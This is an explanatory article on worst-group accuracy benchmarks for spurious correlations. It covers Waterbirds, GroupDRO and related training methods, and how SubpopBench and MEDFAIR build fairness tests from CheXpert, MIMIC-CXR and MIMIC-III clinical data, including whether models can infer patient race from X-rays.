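# Worst-group benchmarks for spurious correlations in chest X-rays, clinical notes and social data

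## What is a worst-group benchmark, and why build one from hospital data?

A worst-group benchmark is a test for classifiers, the computer models that sort photographs, X-rays, comments or clinical notes into classes. Its makers divide the test examples into groups, measure a model's accuracy in each group, and score the model by the lowest result, its worst-group accuracy (WGA). They use the lowest result because a model can classify nearly all the examples correctly and still misclassify most of those in a small group.

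An example's label and one other attribute normally determine its group. The label is the answer that the model has to predict. The attribute is another recorded property, such as the background of a photograph, the sex of a patient, or the hospital that took an X-ray. Examples with the same label and attribute value form one group, so two labels and two attribute values make four groups.

### The Waterbirds example

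The usual example of a worst-group benchmark is Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, from landbirds. The researchers cut the birds out of existing photographs and pasted them onto either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds appear on land.

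That leaves few images in which the bird and background don't match. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) lists the four group sizes but pairs them with the wrong group names. With the names corrected, the 4,795 training images are 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. A model that used only the background would be right on 95% of these images and wrong on every image in the two mismatched groups.

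The link between background and bird type is a spurious correlation, an association between attribute and label that holds in the training data but may not hold where people use the model. A model that predicts the label from the background instead of from the bird itself has taken a shortcut. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) traces many such correlations to how people select their data, and notes that ordinary training favours the attribute when it is easier to learn than the real evidence for the label.

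The table below gives invented results for a model on 1,000 test images. Each cell has the number of correct answers out of the images in that group.

| Label | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 693 of 700 (99%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |
| Waterbird | 9 of 20 (45%) | 228 of 240 (95%) |

The model gets 962 images right, so its average accuracy is 96.2%, but its WGA is 45%. The failure on waterbirds on land appears only when the images are grouped by both label and attribute. By bird type alone, accuracy is 98.0% for landbirds and 91.2% for waterbirds. By background alone, it is 97.5% on land and 92.9% on water.

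Real models show the same pattern. Sagawa and colleagues used ordinary training to fit a standard image network to Waterbirds and measured 97.3% average accuracy and 60.0% WGA. In their test set, they placed each type of bird equally often on land and on water, so that the rare groups had enough pictures for a steady estimate. They then weighted the average accuracy by the training proportions to undo the balancing. They could balance the test set this way only because they made the pictures themselves.

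### Thresholds

Most classifiers output a probability, and a case counts as positive if its probability is above a decision threshold. Worst-group accuracy (WGA) depends on where that threshold is set. All examples in a group have the same label, so a group's accuracy is the share of its cases above the threshold if they are positive, or below it if they are negative. If a hospital lowers the threshold for "ill", accuracy rises or stays the same in every group of ill patients, and falls or stays the same in every group of healthy patients. WGA can therefore change a good deal without any change to the model.

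*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) points out that worst-group accuracy (WGA) is essentially worst-case recall. Recall is the share of true cases of a class that the model gets right, calculated here separately for each attribute value. The paper also introduced SubpopBench, which compares 20 training methods on 12 datasets, four of them clinical.

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, and it doesn't depend on a decision threshold. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance. AUROC requires both positives and negatives, so it can't be computed within a group that has only one label. Researchers compute it for the whole test set or for one attribute value, such as all women.

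### The worst-group objective

Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss over all training examples. The loss on an example grows as the model assigns less probability to the correct label. In Waterbirds, the 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training examples, so a model can do badly on them without raising the average loss much.

Sagawa and colleagues instead look for the model that minimises the largest group risk. The risk of group g, written R(g), is the expected loss on an example from that group.

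This turns out to be the same as protecting the model against any change in the mix of groups. Suppose that the model will later meet the same m groups in unknown proportions q(1), …, q(m), which add up to 1. Its risk on that mixture is

q(1)·R(1) + q(2)·R(2) + … + q(m)·R(m).

A weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, and it equals that term when the mixture contains only the worst group. The least favourable mixture is therefore exactly as bad as the worst group, so minimising error on one also minimises it on the other. In the invented example, a test set with equal numbers from all four groups would lower accuracy to about 80%, and one made up entirely of waterbirds on land would lower it to 45%, the minimum for any mixture of these groups.

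The guarantee covers only changes in the mix of groups. It assumes that the examples within each group stay as they were, so it does not cover a new type of X-ray machine or a shortcut that depends on an unrecorded attribute. It also applies to each group's true risk, whereas training can only lower the loss on the available examples. In a group of 56 pictures, the two can differ greatly.

### Training methods

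GroupDRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, is the training method that Sagawa and colleagues designed for this objective. It keeps a weight for each group, with the weights adding up to 1, and repeats these steps:

1. Take a training example and compute the model's loss on it.
2. Multiply the weight of the example's group by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss.
3. Rescale all the weights so that they again add up to 1.
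4. Adjust the model to reduce its loss on the example, by an amount proportional to the group's weight.

Groups with high loss gain weight, and the model then changes most in response to their examples. The extra computing time is under 5%.

GroupDRO can achieve very little on its own. Large networks can fit every training example, including the rare ones, and once the training loss is close to zero in all groups, there is no worst group left to favour. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces in which the task is to recognise blond hair and the attribute is sex, ERM and GroupDRO both ended with a WGA of 41.1%. Adding a strong penalty on large parameter values kept the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, and GroupDRO then reached 86.7% on CelebA and 84.6% on Waterbirds. With the same penalty, ERM did worse than before, reaching 37.8% on CelebA and 21.3% on Waterbirds, because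 it sacrificed accuracy on the rare groups to keep the average high.

GroupDRO also worked with a rather poor choice of attribute. In one CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced sex with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was still 78.9%.

Reweighting and resampling are simpler remedies that already existed. Reweighting gives more weight to the loss on examples from smaller groups, while resampling draws examples from every group equally often. In a comparison with tuned settings, resampling reached 88.0% WGA on Waterbirds, compared with 63.7% for ERM and 91.4% for GroupDRO. On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, its WGA was slightly lower than ERM's. SubpopBench's versions of both methods balance classes instead of groups, so they don't need attributes.

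GroupDRO needs the attribute of every training example, and recording it can be expensive. In a collection of online comments, someone has to mark every demographic identity that each comment mentions. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) proposed a method, JTT, that doesn't need attributes for the training examples. It trains an ordinary model briefly, collects the training examples that model gets wrong, and trains a second model in which those examples count several times over. Averaged over four datasets, JTT closed 75% of the gap in WGA between ERM and GroupDRO. It still requires attributes in a small validation set, which researchers hold back for model selection, the choice of a method's settings and stopping point.

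Last-layer retraining, or deep feature reweighting (DFR), trains an ordinary network and then refits only its final layer, the one that turns features into a prediction, on a small set with equal numbers from each group. The main evidence for it is an experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues. They took a network with a worst-group accuracy (WGA) of 73.8% on Waterbirds and tested it on the same kind of birds against plain grey, where its accuracy on the worse-scoring type of bird was 93.7%. A second network, which had seen no birds on mismatched backgrounds in training, went from 38.4% to 94%. Both networks had learned to recognise the birds well enough, and their errors came largely from the weight the last layer gave to the background.

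### Why researchers turned to hospital data

Waterbirds tests methods on a correlation deliberately set at 95%, with a known irrelevant feature and a test set that could be balanced at will. This makes for a clean experiment, but a method that succeeds on it may not help with correlations that arise from the way a hospital works.

Machine-learning papers often cite a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues. According to Kirichenko and colleagues, it found that networks trained to recognise pneumonia relied on metal tokens that particular hospitals leave in the X-ray image. Test images from the same hospitals contain the same tokens, so a good average score on them doesn't rule out this reliance.

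Other models made more errors for some groups of patients than for others. Yang and colleagues grouped the patients in their chest X-ray datasets by combinations of race and sex, following earlier work on X-ray models that missed disease more often in under-served patients. Their dataset of clinical notes reproduces one from a 2019 study by Chen, Szolovits and Ghassemi, who had found that the error rates of a model predicting death from the notes differed between demographic groups. An average over all patients would not have shown either problem. The paper that introduced Waterbirds also mentioned medicine, giving image artefacts and patient demographics as examples of changes that predefined groups could represent.

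Hospital data pose two problems that images of birds pasted onto backgrounds do not. Researchers cannot produce more patients of a rare kind, so the small groups stay small in the test set too. Researchers also do not know the correct labels by construction.

### The source collections

Nearly all of the clinical material comes from three collections, which two American hospitals supplied.

| Collection | Hospital | Period | Size | Contents |
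|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital | 2002–2017 | 224,316 images, 65,240 patients | Chest X-rays |
| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, Boston | 2011–2016 | 377,110 images, about 65,000 patients | Chest X-rays and reports |
| MIMIC-III | Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, Boston | 2001–2012 | 49,785 admissions, 38,597 adult patients | Intensive-care records, including notes |

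*CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) gathered X-rays of both inpatients and outpatients. For the Boston images, *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) started from a narrower group, patients admitted to the emergency department. MIMIC-III covers even sicker people. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) reports that 11.5% of its adult admissions ended in death in hospital. The notes in SubpopBench come from MIMIC-III rather than its much larger successor, MIMIC-IV, which covers about 364,627 people according to *M3*, a paper on searching clinical data with language models.

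All three datasets are free for research, on conditions. Stanford AIMI's *AIMI Shared Datasets* limits the imaging centre's collections to non-commercial research. Stanford AIMI's *CheXpert Demo Data* describes a separate dataset with patients' self-reported race, which researchers must join to the CheXpert images to group them by race. The MIMIC collections are on PhysioNet, a repository of medical research data. Researchers who want the MIMIC-III notes or the original MIMIC-CXR files must first complete a course on research with human subjects and sign an agreement not to identify patients or pass the data on. For the version of MIMIC-CXR with ready-made labels, the agreement also requires them to release the code behind any publication, so outsiders can see how a benchmark was built, though they must apply for access to the data before they can rebuild it.

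Software, rather than doctors, labelled most of the X-rays in these benchmarks. Irvin and colleagues wrote a program that reads the radiologist's report and fills in 14 labels: twelve abnormalities, one label for support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, and "No Finding", the usual prediction target in the benchmarks. The program searches the report's summary for phrases from a list that radiologists drew up, then applies grammatical rules to decide whether each mention is positive, negative ("no evidence of") or uncertain ("cannot exclude"). One positive mention makes the label positive, and an uncertain mention counts only if there is no positive one. Johnson and colleagues ran this program and a second one, NegBio, on the Boston reports. Both programs make mistakes, which pass into the benchmarks. The deaths in MIMIC-III come instead from hospital records and the files of the US Social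 Security Administration.

*MIMIC-CXR-JPG* (Johnson, Lungren and colleagues, 2024) explains that the software assigns the label "No Finding" when the report mentions none of the twelve abnormalities as present or possible, and none of a further list of common findings such as overinflated lungs. Support devices do not rule out the label, so an X-ray whose report mentions only a chest drain can still be a "No Finding".

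## How are CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR turned into benchmarks?

For SubpopBench, Yang and colleagues reduced each X-ray collection to the yes-or-no question of whether an image has the label "No Finding". A positive case is therefore a patient who appears healthy, the reverse of ordinary medical usage, and a false positive is an ill patient whom the model classifies as healthy. The task doesn't use the other thirteen labels, so an X-ray with a collapsed lung and one with a slightly enlarged heart are both negative, and missing either counts as the same error.

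The attribute combines race (White, Black or Other) and sex, which gives six values. Combining these with the two labels gives twelve groups, such as Black women with "No Finding" or White men without it.

Race labels for the Boston patients, like those for the Stanford patients, come separately from the images. According to SubpopBench's *Downloading Clinical Data*, a page of instructions for rebuilding the datasets, users take them from the patient and admission tables of MIMIC-IV. Stanford AIMI cites work in which deep-learning models easily predicted patients' self-reported race from medical images, including those in CheXpert. A model could therefore use race as a shortcut even if it isn't given the labels.

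### The split into training and test images

Yang and colleagues report these counts:

| | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 167,093 | 303,591 |
| Validation images | 22,280 | 17,859 |
| Test images | 33,419 | 35,717 |
| Largest training group | 51,606 (30.9%) | 68,575 (22.6%) |
| Smallest training group | 506 (0.3%) | 7,846 (2.6%) |

They describe a random split of MIMIC-CXR into 85% training, 5% validation and 10% test images, and say that they processed CheXpert in the same way. The MIMIC-CXR counts match that description, but the CheXpert counts give a split of 75%, 10% and 15%. The difference does no obvious harm, but anyone who rebuilds the benchmark from the written description will get a different test set.

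Group sizes are much more uneven in CheXpert, where the largest group is about 100 times the size of the smallest, than in MIMIC-CXR, where it is about nine times the size. Much of the difference comes from the labels, since about 10% of CheXpert images are labeled "No Finding", compared with about 40% in MIMIC-CXR. The smallest CheXpert group, with 506 images, therefore almost certainly consists of "No Finding" images from one of the rarer combinations of race and sex. A random split would put only about 100 of them in the test set.

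Most patients' images could also end up on both sides of the split. CheXpert averages 3.4 images per patient and MIMIC-CXR nearly six. Yang and colleagues call the split random and don't say that they kept each patient's images together. They probably didn't keep them together, because in both datasets the numbers of training, validation and test images match round percentages of the total to within one image. Patients have different numbers of X-rays, so a split by patient would almost certainly have missed those percentages by more than that.

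If the split was by image, the training and test sets share many patients. Suppose a CheXpert patient has four images and one of them is in the test set. The chance that at least one of the other three is in the training set is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. Some of these images would come from the same examination and have the same label, since a front view and a side view taken together share one report. A model could then get test images right partly by recognising a patient's anatomy or pacemaker. That would raise scores for all methods, and probably more for those that fit the training images closely.

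*MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022), a benchmark of fairness methods for medical images, puts all of a patient's X-rays in the same part of the split, so no patient appears in both the training and test data.

### Training and tuning

The X-ray models in SubpopBench start from ResNet-50, a standard image network already trained on everyday photographs. The researchers shrink and crop each X-ray to 224 × 224 pixels, then train for 20,000 steps on CheXpert or 30,000 on MIMIC-CXR. The small images save computing time, but Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, warn that shrinking X-rays can obscure small signs such as lung nodules, and one nodule is enough to rule out the label "No Finding".

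The benchmark's 20 training methods include ERM, GroupDRO, JTT and last-layer retraining, along with several methods for class imbalance. Each method goes through the same steps:

1. Draw 16 random combinations of hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, and train a model with each.
2. Choose the combination with the best score on the validation set, normally the highest WGA.
3. Train again with those hyperparameters under three random seeds, which determine the chance elements of training, and report the mean and standard deviation.

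The equal budget matters because a new method can easily beat an untuned baseline. Running 20 methods on one dataset, with 16 trials and three final runs each, produces 380 trained models.

Yang and colleagues ran this procedure in three settings, where the method has attributes for both the training and validation images, only the validation images, or neither. They report the third setting by default and call it the hardest but most realistic. It's less realistic for X-rays than for photographs from the web, since hospitals usually know their patients' age and sex.

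### What happens to group methods without attributes

Without the attributes, a method can't assign images to the twelve groups, so it uses the two labels, "No Finding" and everything else, as groups instead. GroupDRO then keeps two weights instead of twelve and raises the weight of whichever label has the higher loss. Last-layer retraining uses equal numbers of images from each label, and model selection uses the lowest accuracy on either label instead of WGA. Only the final test still uses all twelve groups.

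The loss on a label is an average over the six attribute values. If R(a, y) is the risk for attribute value a and label y, and p(a | y) is the share of images with label y that have attribute value a, then

R(y) = Σₐ p(a | y)·R(a, y).

A small group has little effect on the average risk for its label. The group of 506 makes up about 3% of CheXpert's roughly 16,700 training images with "No Finding". If accuracy in that group fell from 80% to 50%, accuracy on all these images would fall by less than one percentage point. Minimising the worse of the two label risks therefore protects patients with the rarer label as a whole, but it gives no particular protection to Black women or any other small group among them.

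Mixup trains on blends of randomly chosen pairs of examples, while LISA uses attributes to choose the pairs. In the published results for the setting without attributes, the two methods have identical means and standard deviations on all twelve datasets, presumably because LISA had no attributes to choose pairs by. Those results cover 17 of the 20 methods. The other three try to learn features that work equally well across groups, and they require attributes in training.

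In the default setting, GroupDRO can correct for class imbalance but can't deliberately balance races or sexes. This limitation affects how to interpret a gain over ERM on CheXpert or MIMIC-CXR.

### Three values for race

The value "Other" covers every patient who is neither White nor Black, including Asian and Hispanic patients. Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023) found in *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance* that even the usual census categories may be too broad. They studied about 418,000 emergency department visits by 201,000 patients at the Boston hospital that supplied MIMIC-CXR. Patients had reported their own race, some as "Asian" and others more specifically as "Asian – Chinese", for example, which gave 26 specific groups within four broad ones: White, Black, Hispanic/Latino and Asian.

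The researchers tested five risk scores. Two were existing formulas based mainly on vital signs, and three were models trained on the hospital's data. The scores predicted whether a patient would be admitted, would die or need intensive care, or would return within 72 hours. Performance often varied more within a broad racial or ethnic group than between these groups. On all three outcomes, the models performed significantly worse for Brazilian patients, whom the hospital codes as "White", than for White patients as a whole. Among Hispanic patients, the admission model performed worse than average for Colombians and Mexicans and better for Salvadorans.

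Results for small groups vary by chance, so Movva and colleagues repeated the training and testing of their models on 1,000 random splits and corrected for the number of comparisons. They looked for specific groups that differed significantly from the broad group containing them. For the false positive rate, they found at least one such group in every broad group and for every outcome. This rate is closely related to WGA because it is one minus the accuracy on negative cases. For AUROC, which measures how well the scores rank patients rather than the errors at a fixed threshold, they found a significant difference in only half of the 12 combinations of broad group and outcome.

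The study shows that patients within a broad category can differ in their symptoms, in how often they have the outcome, and in how those symptoms relate to the outcome. The scores use age, vital signs and medical history, so the study doesn't show that X-ray models vary in the same way, but any of these differences could also affect an X-ray model. A WGA computed with three race values averages over these differences, and the true worst group may be hidden inside "Other" or "White".

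However, finer groups would be hard to use in a benchmark. Only about 20% of the patients gave a more specific group than the broad one, and some of those groups were small, such as the hospital's 250 Cuban patients in the study. Dividing them by sex and label and keeping a tenth for testing would leave very few patients in each test group.

### Age and other missing attributes

SubpopBench also leaves out age, which earlier researchers had included. *CheXclusion* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared X-ray models' true positive rates by sex, age, race and type of health insurance, which it used as a rough indicator of income and social position. It found disparities in all three public datasets it used, including CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR.

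Age is a serious omission because it is more closely linked to the label than race or sex. In the CheXpert data that Zong and colleagues prepared, about 20% of images from patients aged 20 to 40 are labelled "No Finding", compared with under 4% from patients over 80. The figure is about 10% for both men and women. A model that relied on signs of ageing could miss disease in younger patients and give false alarms in older ones, and measuring accuracy by race and sex might not reveal these errors.

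Adding five age bands would turn the twelve groups into sixty and split CheXpert's group of 506 images into five. Testing race, sex and age separately would avoid such small groups, but it would miss problems that affect only a combination, such as older Black women.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge considering only one attribute in each dataset, here the combination of race and sex. They cite earlier work in which training a model to rely less on one spurious attribute made it rely more on another. A method could therefore raise the benchmark's WGA on the twelve groups while making the model more dependent on age, the angle of the X-ray or a visible chest tube.

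### MEDFAIR's choices

Zong and colleagues also predict "No Finding" from CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, but they made different decisions about almost everything else. Their benchmark compares 11 methods on ten datasets, which also include skin photographs, retinal images, and CT and MRI scans. The designs for the two X-ray collections compare as follows:

| | Yang and colleagues | Zong and colleagues |
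|---|---|---|
| Attributes | Race and sex combined | Race, sex and age, one at a time |
| Race | White, Black, Other | White, non-White |
| Groups | Attribute and label | Attribute alone |
| Main worst-group score | Accuracy | AUROC |
| Hyperparameter search | 16 random trials | 20 trials, guided by earlier results |
| Images | 222,792 and 357,167 | 222,793 and 370,955 |

They group race even more coarsely, but divide patients into five age bands. Because they score by AUROC, each group contains all the patients with one attribute value, whatever their label. The groups are therefore larger, and the main score doesn't depend on a decision threshold.

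Comparing AUROC across groups also hides some unequal errors. If a model raised its "No Finding" score by the same amount for every Black patient, the ranking among Black patients would stay the same, and so would their AUROC. But at a threshold shared by all patients, the model would wrongly label more Black patients as healthy. Zong and colleagues therefore also report false positive and false negative rates for each group.

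Zong and colleagues measure fairness by the AUROC of the worst group and by the gap between the best and worst groups. A model can close the gap by getting worse for the group it served best, which is a well-known flaw of that measure. For diagnosis, they argue for aiming at the best possible result in the worst group, because helping one patient needn't harm another. They consider the gap more relevant when patients compete for something scarce, such as intensive-care beds.

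The comparison also covers three rules for selecting a model. The first picks the model with the best overall performance. The second considers only models for which no alternative does better on one group without doing worse on another, and picks the one with the highest worst-group AUROC. The third picks the model whose group AUROCs are closest to the best that any model achieved for each group. SubpopBench also compares several selection rules, but for its main results it selects models by worst-group accuracy or, when attributes are unavailable, by worst-class accuracy.

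Zong and colleagues also test models trained at one hospital on images from the other, to check whether models that are fair at Stanford are also fair in Boston, and vice versa. SubpopBench's versions of CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR each use a single hospital for training and testing. A later benchmark, *FairMedFM* (2024), applies fairness tests to 20 foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks. It covers 17 medical-image datasets. Eight of these are for segmentation, in which the model outlines a structure such as an organ instead of assigning a label.

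## Is there a spurious correlation between the groups and the labels?

In Waterbirds, the background predicts the type of bird because the researchers built the dataset that way. CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR weren't designed so that race or sex would predict "No Finding", and perhaps neither attribute does. If neither does, low worst-group accuracy on these datasets would need another explanation, and a method designed to stop models relying on an attribute might have nothing to correct.

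### Four kinds of shift

Yang and colleagues separate the possible causes with a formula. They treat an input x as a combination of core features, which are the real evidence for the label y, and an attribute a. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(y | x) = [P(core | y) / P(core)] · [P(a | y, core) / P(a | core)] · P(y).

The core term, P(core | y) / P(core), is the frequency of the core features among cases with label y divided by their frequency among all cases. The attribute term, P(a | y, core) / P(a | core), is the same ratio for the attribute, calculated only among cases with the same core features. The class term, P(y), is the share of all cases with label y.

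Suppose that 10% of the X-rays in a collection are healthy, and that a certain lung appearance is five times as common in healthy X-rays as in all X-rays. The core term of 5 raises the probability of "healthy" from 10% to 50%. Suppose also that half of all X-rays with this appearance come from hospital A and half from hospital B, but 80% of the healthy ones come from A. The attribute term is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for hospital A and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for hospital B. The probability of "healthy" is then 80% for an X-ray from A and 20% for one from B, although the lungs look the same.

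The attribute can have this effect only because the lungs' appearance leaves some doubt about the label. If the core features determined the label, the attribute term for the correct label would always be 1. X-rays often leave such doubt. *From Detection to Mitigation* (Mottez, Fay and colleagues, 2025) compared eight radiologists' readings of CheXpert test cases and found that, on average, about 9% of the radiologists disagreed with the majority.

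Yang and colleagues use the formula to define four kinds of shift between training and test data. In the table below, MIMICNotes is SubpopBench's set of clinical notes for predicting death, with sex as the attribute. CXRMultisite mixes X-rays from both hospitals so that 90% of patients with pneumonia come from MIMIC-CXR and 90% of healthy patients come from CheXpert.

| Shift | In the training data | Clinical datasets |
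|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | An attribute value tends to occur with one label | CXRMultisite |
| Attribute imbalance | One attribute value is much rarer than another | MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, CXRMultisite |
| Class imbalance | One label is much rarer than another | CheXpert, MIMICNotes, CXRMultisite |
| Attribute generalisation | An attribute value is missing | None |

A spurious correlation distorts the attribute term, and class imbalance distorts the class term. Yang and colleagues also trace the harm from attribute imbalance to the attribute term, but that explanation holds only if the imbalance differs between labels. If 90% of patients are White whatever their label, the term is 0.9/0.9 for White patients and 0.1/0.1 for everyone else, which is 1 in both cases. Rarity can still do harm, because the model has fewer examples of how disease looks in the rarer patients. Yang and colleagues'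 experiments fit this second explanation. On datasets with attribute imbalance, balancing the data for the layers that learn features helped slightly, but balancing it for the final layer made no difference.

CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR are split at random, so strictly speaking there is no shift between their training and test data. The only shift comes from the metric, because WGA gives a group with 100 test images the same weight as one with 10,000.

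### Measuring the correlation

Two common measures of the association between attribute and label are Cramér's V and normalised mutual information. Both run from 0 (no association) to 1 (each determines the other). Take an invented collection of 1,000 X-rays:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 400 | 100 |
| Ill | 100 | 400 |

Cramér's V compares these counts with the ones to expect if hospital and label were unrelated, here 250 in every cell. The chi-squared statistic χ² adds up (observed − expected)²/expected over the cells, which gives 4 × 150²/250 = 360. Then

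V = √(χ² / (n·(k − 1))),

where n is the number of cases and k is the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller. For this table, V = √(360/1,000) = 0.6.

Normalised mutual information starts from entropy, H(Y) = −Σ p(y)·log₂ p(y), which measures uncertainty in bits. An even split between two labels has an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information between attribute and label,

I(A;Y) = Σ p(a, y)·log₂[p(a, y) / (p(a)·p(y))],

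is the average reduction in uncertainty about the label from learning the attribute. In the example it is 0.278 bits. The normalised version is 2·I(A;Y) / (H(A) + H(Y)), or 2 × 0.278/2 = 0.28. It is less than half of Cramér's V for the same table, so a value on one scale means little on the other.

Yang and colleagues published both measures for their datasets, along with the class gap, which is the share of cases with the most common label minus the share with the least common one:

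| Dataset | Attribute | Cramér's V | Normalised mutual information | Class gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| CXRMultisite | Hospital | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.97 |
| CelebA | Sex | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.70 |
| CivilComments | Identity mentioned | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.65 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Race and sex | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| CheXpert | Race and sex | 0.03 | under 0.001 | 0.80 |
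| MIMICNotes | Sex | 0.01 | under 0.0001 | 0.81 |

Recalculating the normalised values from the other published figures requires a unit conversion, because the mutual information appears to be in nats, which are based on natural logarithms, while the entropies are in bits. For Waterbirds, the unconverted figures give 0.46 instead of the correct 0.67.

When there are two labels and p is the share of all cases with one of them, multiplying Cramér's V by √(p(1 − p)) gives the standard deviation of that share across the attribute values, weighted by the number of cases with each value. In CheXpert, about 10% of images have the label "No Finding", and the standard deviation across the six combinations of race and sex is only about one percentage point. In MIMICNotes, the standard deviation of the death rate between men and women is about 0.3 points. The standard deviation is larger in MIMIC-CXR,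 about seven points around an average of 40%.

CheXpert and MIMICNotes, as built here, therefore contain almost no correlation between attribute and label for a model to exploit, so they mainly test class imbalance. A model that labeled every CheXpert image abnormal would be right about 90% of the time and have a WGA of zero, without using race or sex. In the benchmark's default setting, ERM reached a WGA of 41.7% on CheXpert. Resampling, which balances only the labels here, raised this to 74.3%. On MIMIC-CXR, where the labels are more even, resampling lowered WGA from 68.6% to 67.5%. On MIMICNotes, it raised WGA only slightly, from 80.4% to 82.6%.

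Cramér's V is low when one label is rare, even if the attribute is highly informative. In CXRMultisite, fewer than 2% of the images show pneumonia, but the group sizes imply a rate of about 13% among the images from MIMIC-CXR and 0.2% among those from CheXpert. About 90% of the images with pneumonia come from MIMIC-CXR, and about 90% of those without it come from CheXpert. If the two labels were equally common, the same split would give a V of 0.8 instead of 0.32. Label rarity doesn't explain the low value for the CheXpert benchmark, because the same adjustment would raise it only from 0.03 to about 0.05.

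The measure also gives little weight to small groups, which a worst-group benchmark is meant to protect. Mottez and colleagues found an enlarged heart in 18.3% of CheXpert images from Black patients, compared with 11.5% for White and 12.9% for Asian patients. Black patients contributed only 7% of the images, so Cramér's V for race and this diagnosis is about 0.05, even though their rate is more than 1.5 times the rate for White patients. Fluid around the lungs was less common in Black patients than in White patients (33.3% and 40.0%). "No Finding" combines all the diseases into one label, so differences in opposite directions can cancel out.

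### Can a model read the attribute?

A model can't use the correlation between an attribute and the label if it can't infer the attribute from the input. Yang and colleagues note that their measures don't account for this, though they expect most attributes in their datasets to be easy to infer. Backgrounds clearly are, but race in an X-ray is less obvious, since radiologists generally believe they can't see it.

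Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained standard image networks to predict patients' self-reported race. On chest X-rays from the same hospital as the training images, the networks reached an AUROC of about 0.98 for Asian, Black and White patients, in both MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. A network trained on MIMIC-CXR still reached 0.95 to 0.96 on CheXpert, and one trained on CheXpert reached 0.96 to 0.97 on MIMIC-CXR.

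The researchers then tested whether the networks were predicting race indirectly, through traits such as build or disease. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.55, barely above chance, and the disease labels alone reached at most 0.61. A model given age, sex, disease and build together reached 0.65. Among MIMIC-CXR images labelled "No Finding", the networks still reached 0.91 to 0.95, so they weren't relying only on diseases that are more common in one race. Dimming the brightest parts of the image to hide differences in bone density had little effect. However, the AUROC was only 0.75 after training on images with an equal distribution of diseases, which could mean that disease does contribute, or could reflect a smaller training set.

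Models could also predict race from shrunken images. The AUROC stayed above 0.95 at 160 × 160 pixels, smaller than the 224 × 224 images in SubpopBench, and was better than chance even at 4 × 4.

Researchers still disagree about what the networks recognise. *RadDiff* (2026) introduces a system that describes in words how two sets of X-rays differ. It compares White and Asian patients and attributes race prediction largely to non-biological factors, such as how staff take the images. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that models predicted age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart but predicted race poorly, and that the race predictions didn't carry over well to other institutions. It concludes that the models inferred race from other characteristics that differ between racial groups. For chest X-rays, Gichoya and colleagues' results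 across hospitals count against a purely local cue, as does their finding that accuracy held up within a single hospital location and on a single type of equipment, but they couldn't identify the feature responsible.

A network trained to recognise race may use features that a diagnostic network never learns. The study's preprint, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), tested this by taking a network trained to detect disease in MIMIC-CXR and retraining only its last layer to predict race. The AUROC was 0.80 for Asian, 0.86 for Black and 0.84 for White patients. Mottez and colleagues did much the same with a diagnostic network trained on CheXpert and reached 0.93 for sex, 0.82 for age (over or under 70) and 0.77 for race.

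The features of newer models similarly contain information about race, but it is harder to extract than information about sex or age. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) used linear classifiers to predict sex and race from the features of three foundation models on CheXpert. The AUROC was 0.89 to 1.00 for sex but only 0.68 to 0.78 for race. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) examined models that learn by matching images with text. Simple classifiers could predict sex and age from every model's features, but some of these classifiers did little better than chance on race, and only a small neural network predicted it reliably.

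### Is the attribute easier to learn than the disease?

An attribute can be harmless even if it is visible and perfectly correlated with the label. Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) argue in *Beyond Distribution Shift* that such an attribute hurts a model only if it is easier for the model to learn than the core features. They measured difficulty by prediction depth, the number of layers a network needs before its prediction for an image stops changing.

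Their main experiment used pairs of pictures, one above the other. The bottom picture, a coat or a dress, was the core feature. The top picture was a spurious feature that matched the label in every training example. After training, the researchers blanked out the top half and tested the network on the clothes alone:

| Top picture | Depth of top picture | Depth of clothes | Accuracy on clothes alone |
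|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane or car | 6.8 | 3.9 | 98.95% |
| Handwritten 0 or 1 | 2.2 | 3.9 | 50.75% |

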